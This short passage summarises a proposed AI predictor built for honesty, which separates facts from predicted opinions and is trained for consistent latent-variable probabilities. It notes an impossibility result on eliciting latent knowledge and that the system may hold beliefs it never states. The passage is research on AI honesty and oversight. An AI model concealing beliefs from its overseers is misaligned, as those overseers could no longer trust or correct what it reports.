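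*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor whose knowledge is easier to query. It handles statements of fact separately from statements about what people say, so a user can ask whether code is correct without getting a prediction of the engineer's opinion. It must also name the latent variables behind its predictions, and training penalizes it when their probabilities are inconsistent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies its results to predictors of this kind as well as to agents, so rewarding correct answers would not by itself guarantee honesty here either. The proposal relies on the additional consistency requirements, which apply only to knowledge the system can put into words. The proposal acknowledges that the system's other internal representations could contain beliefs it never states.
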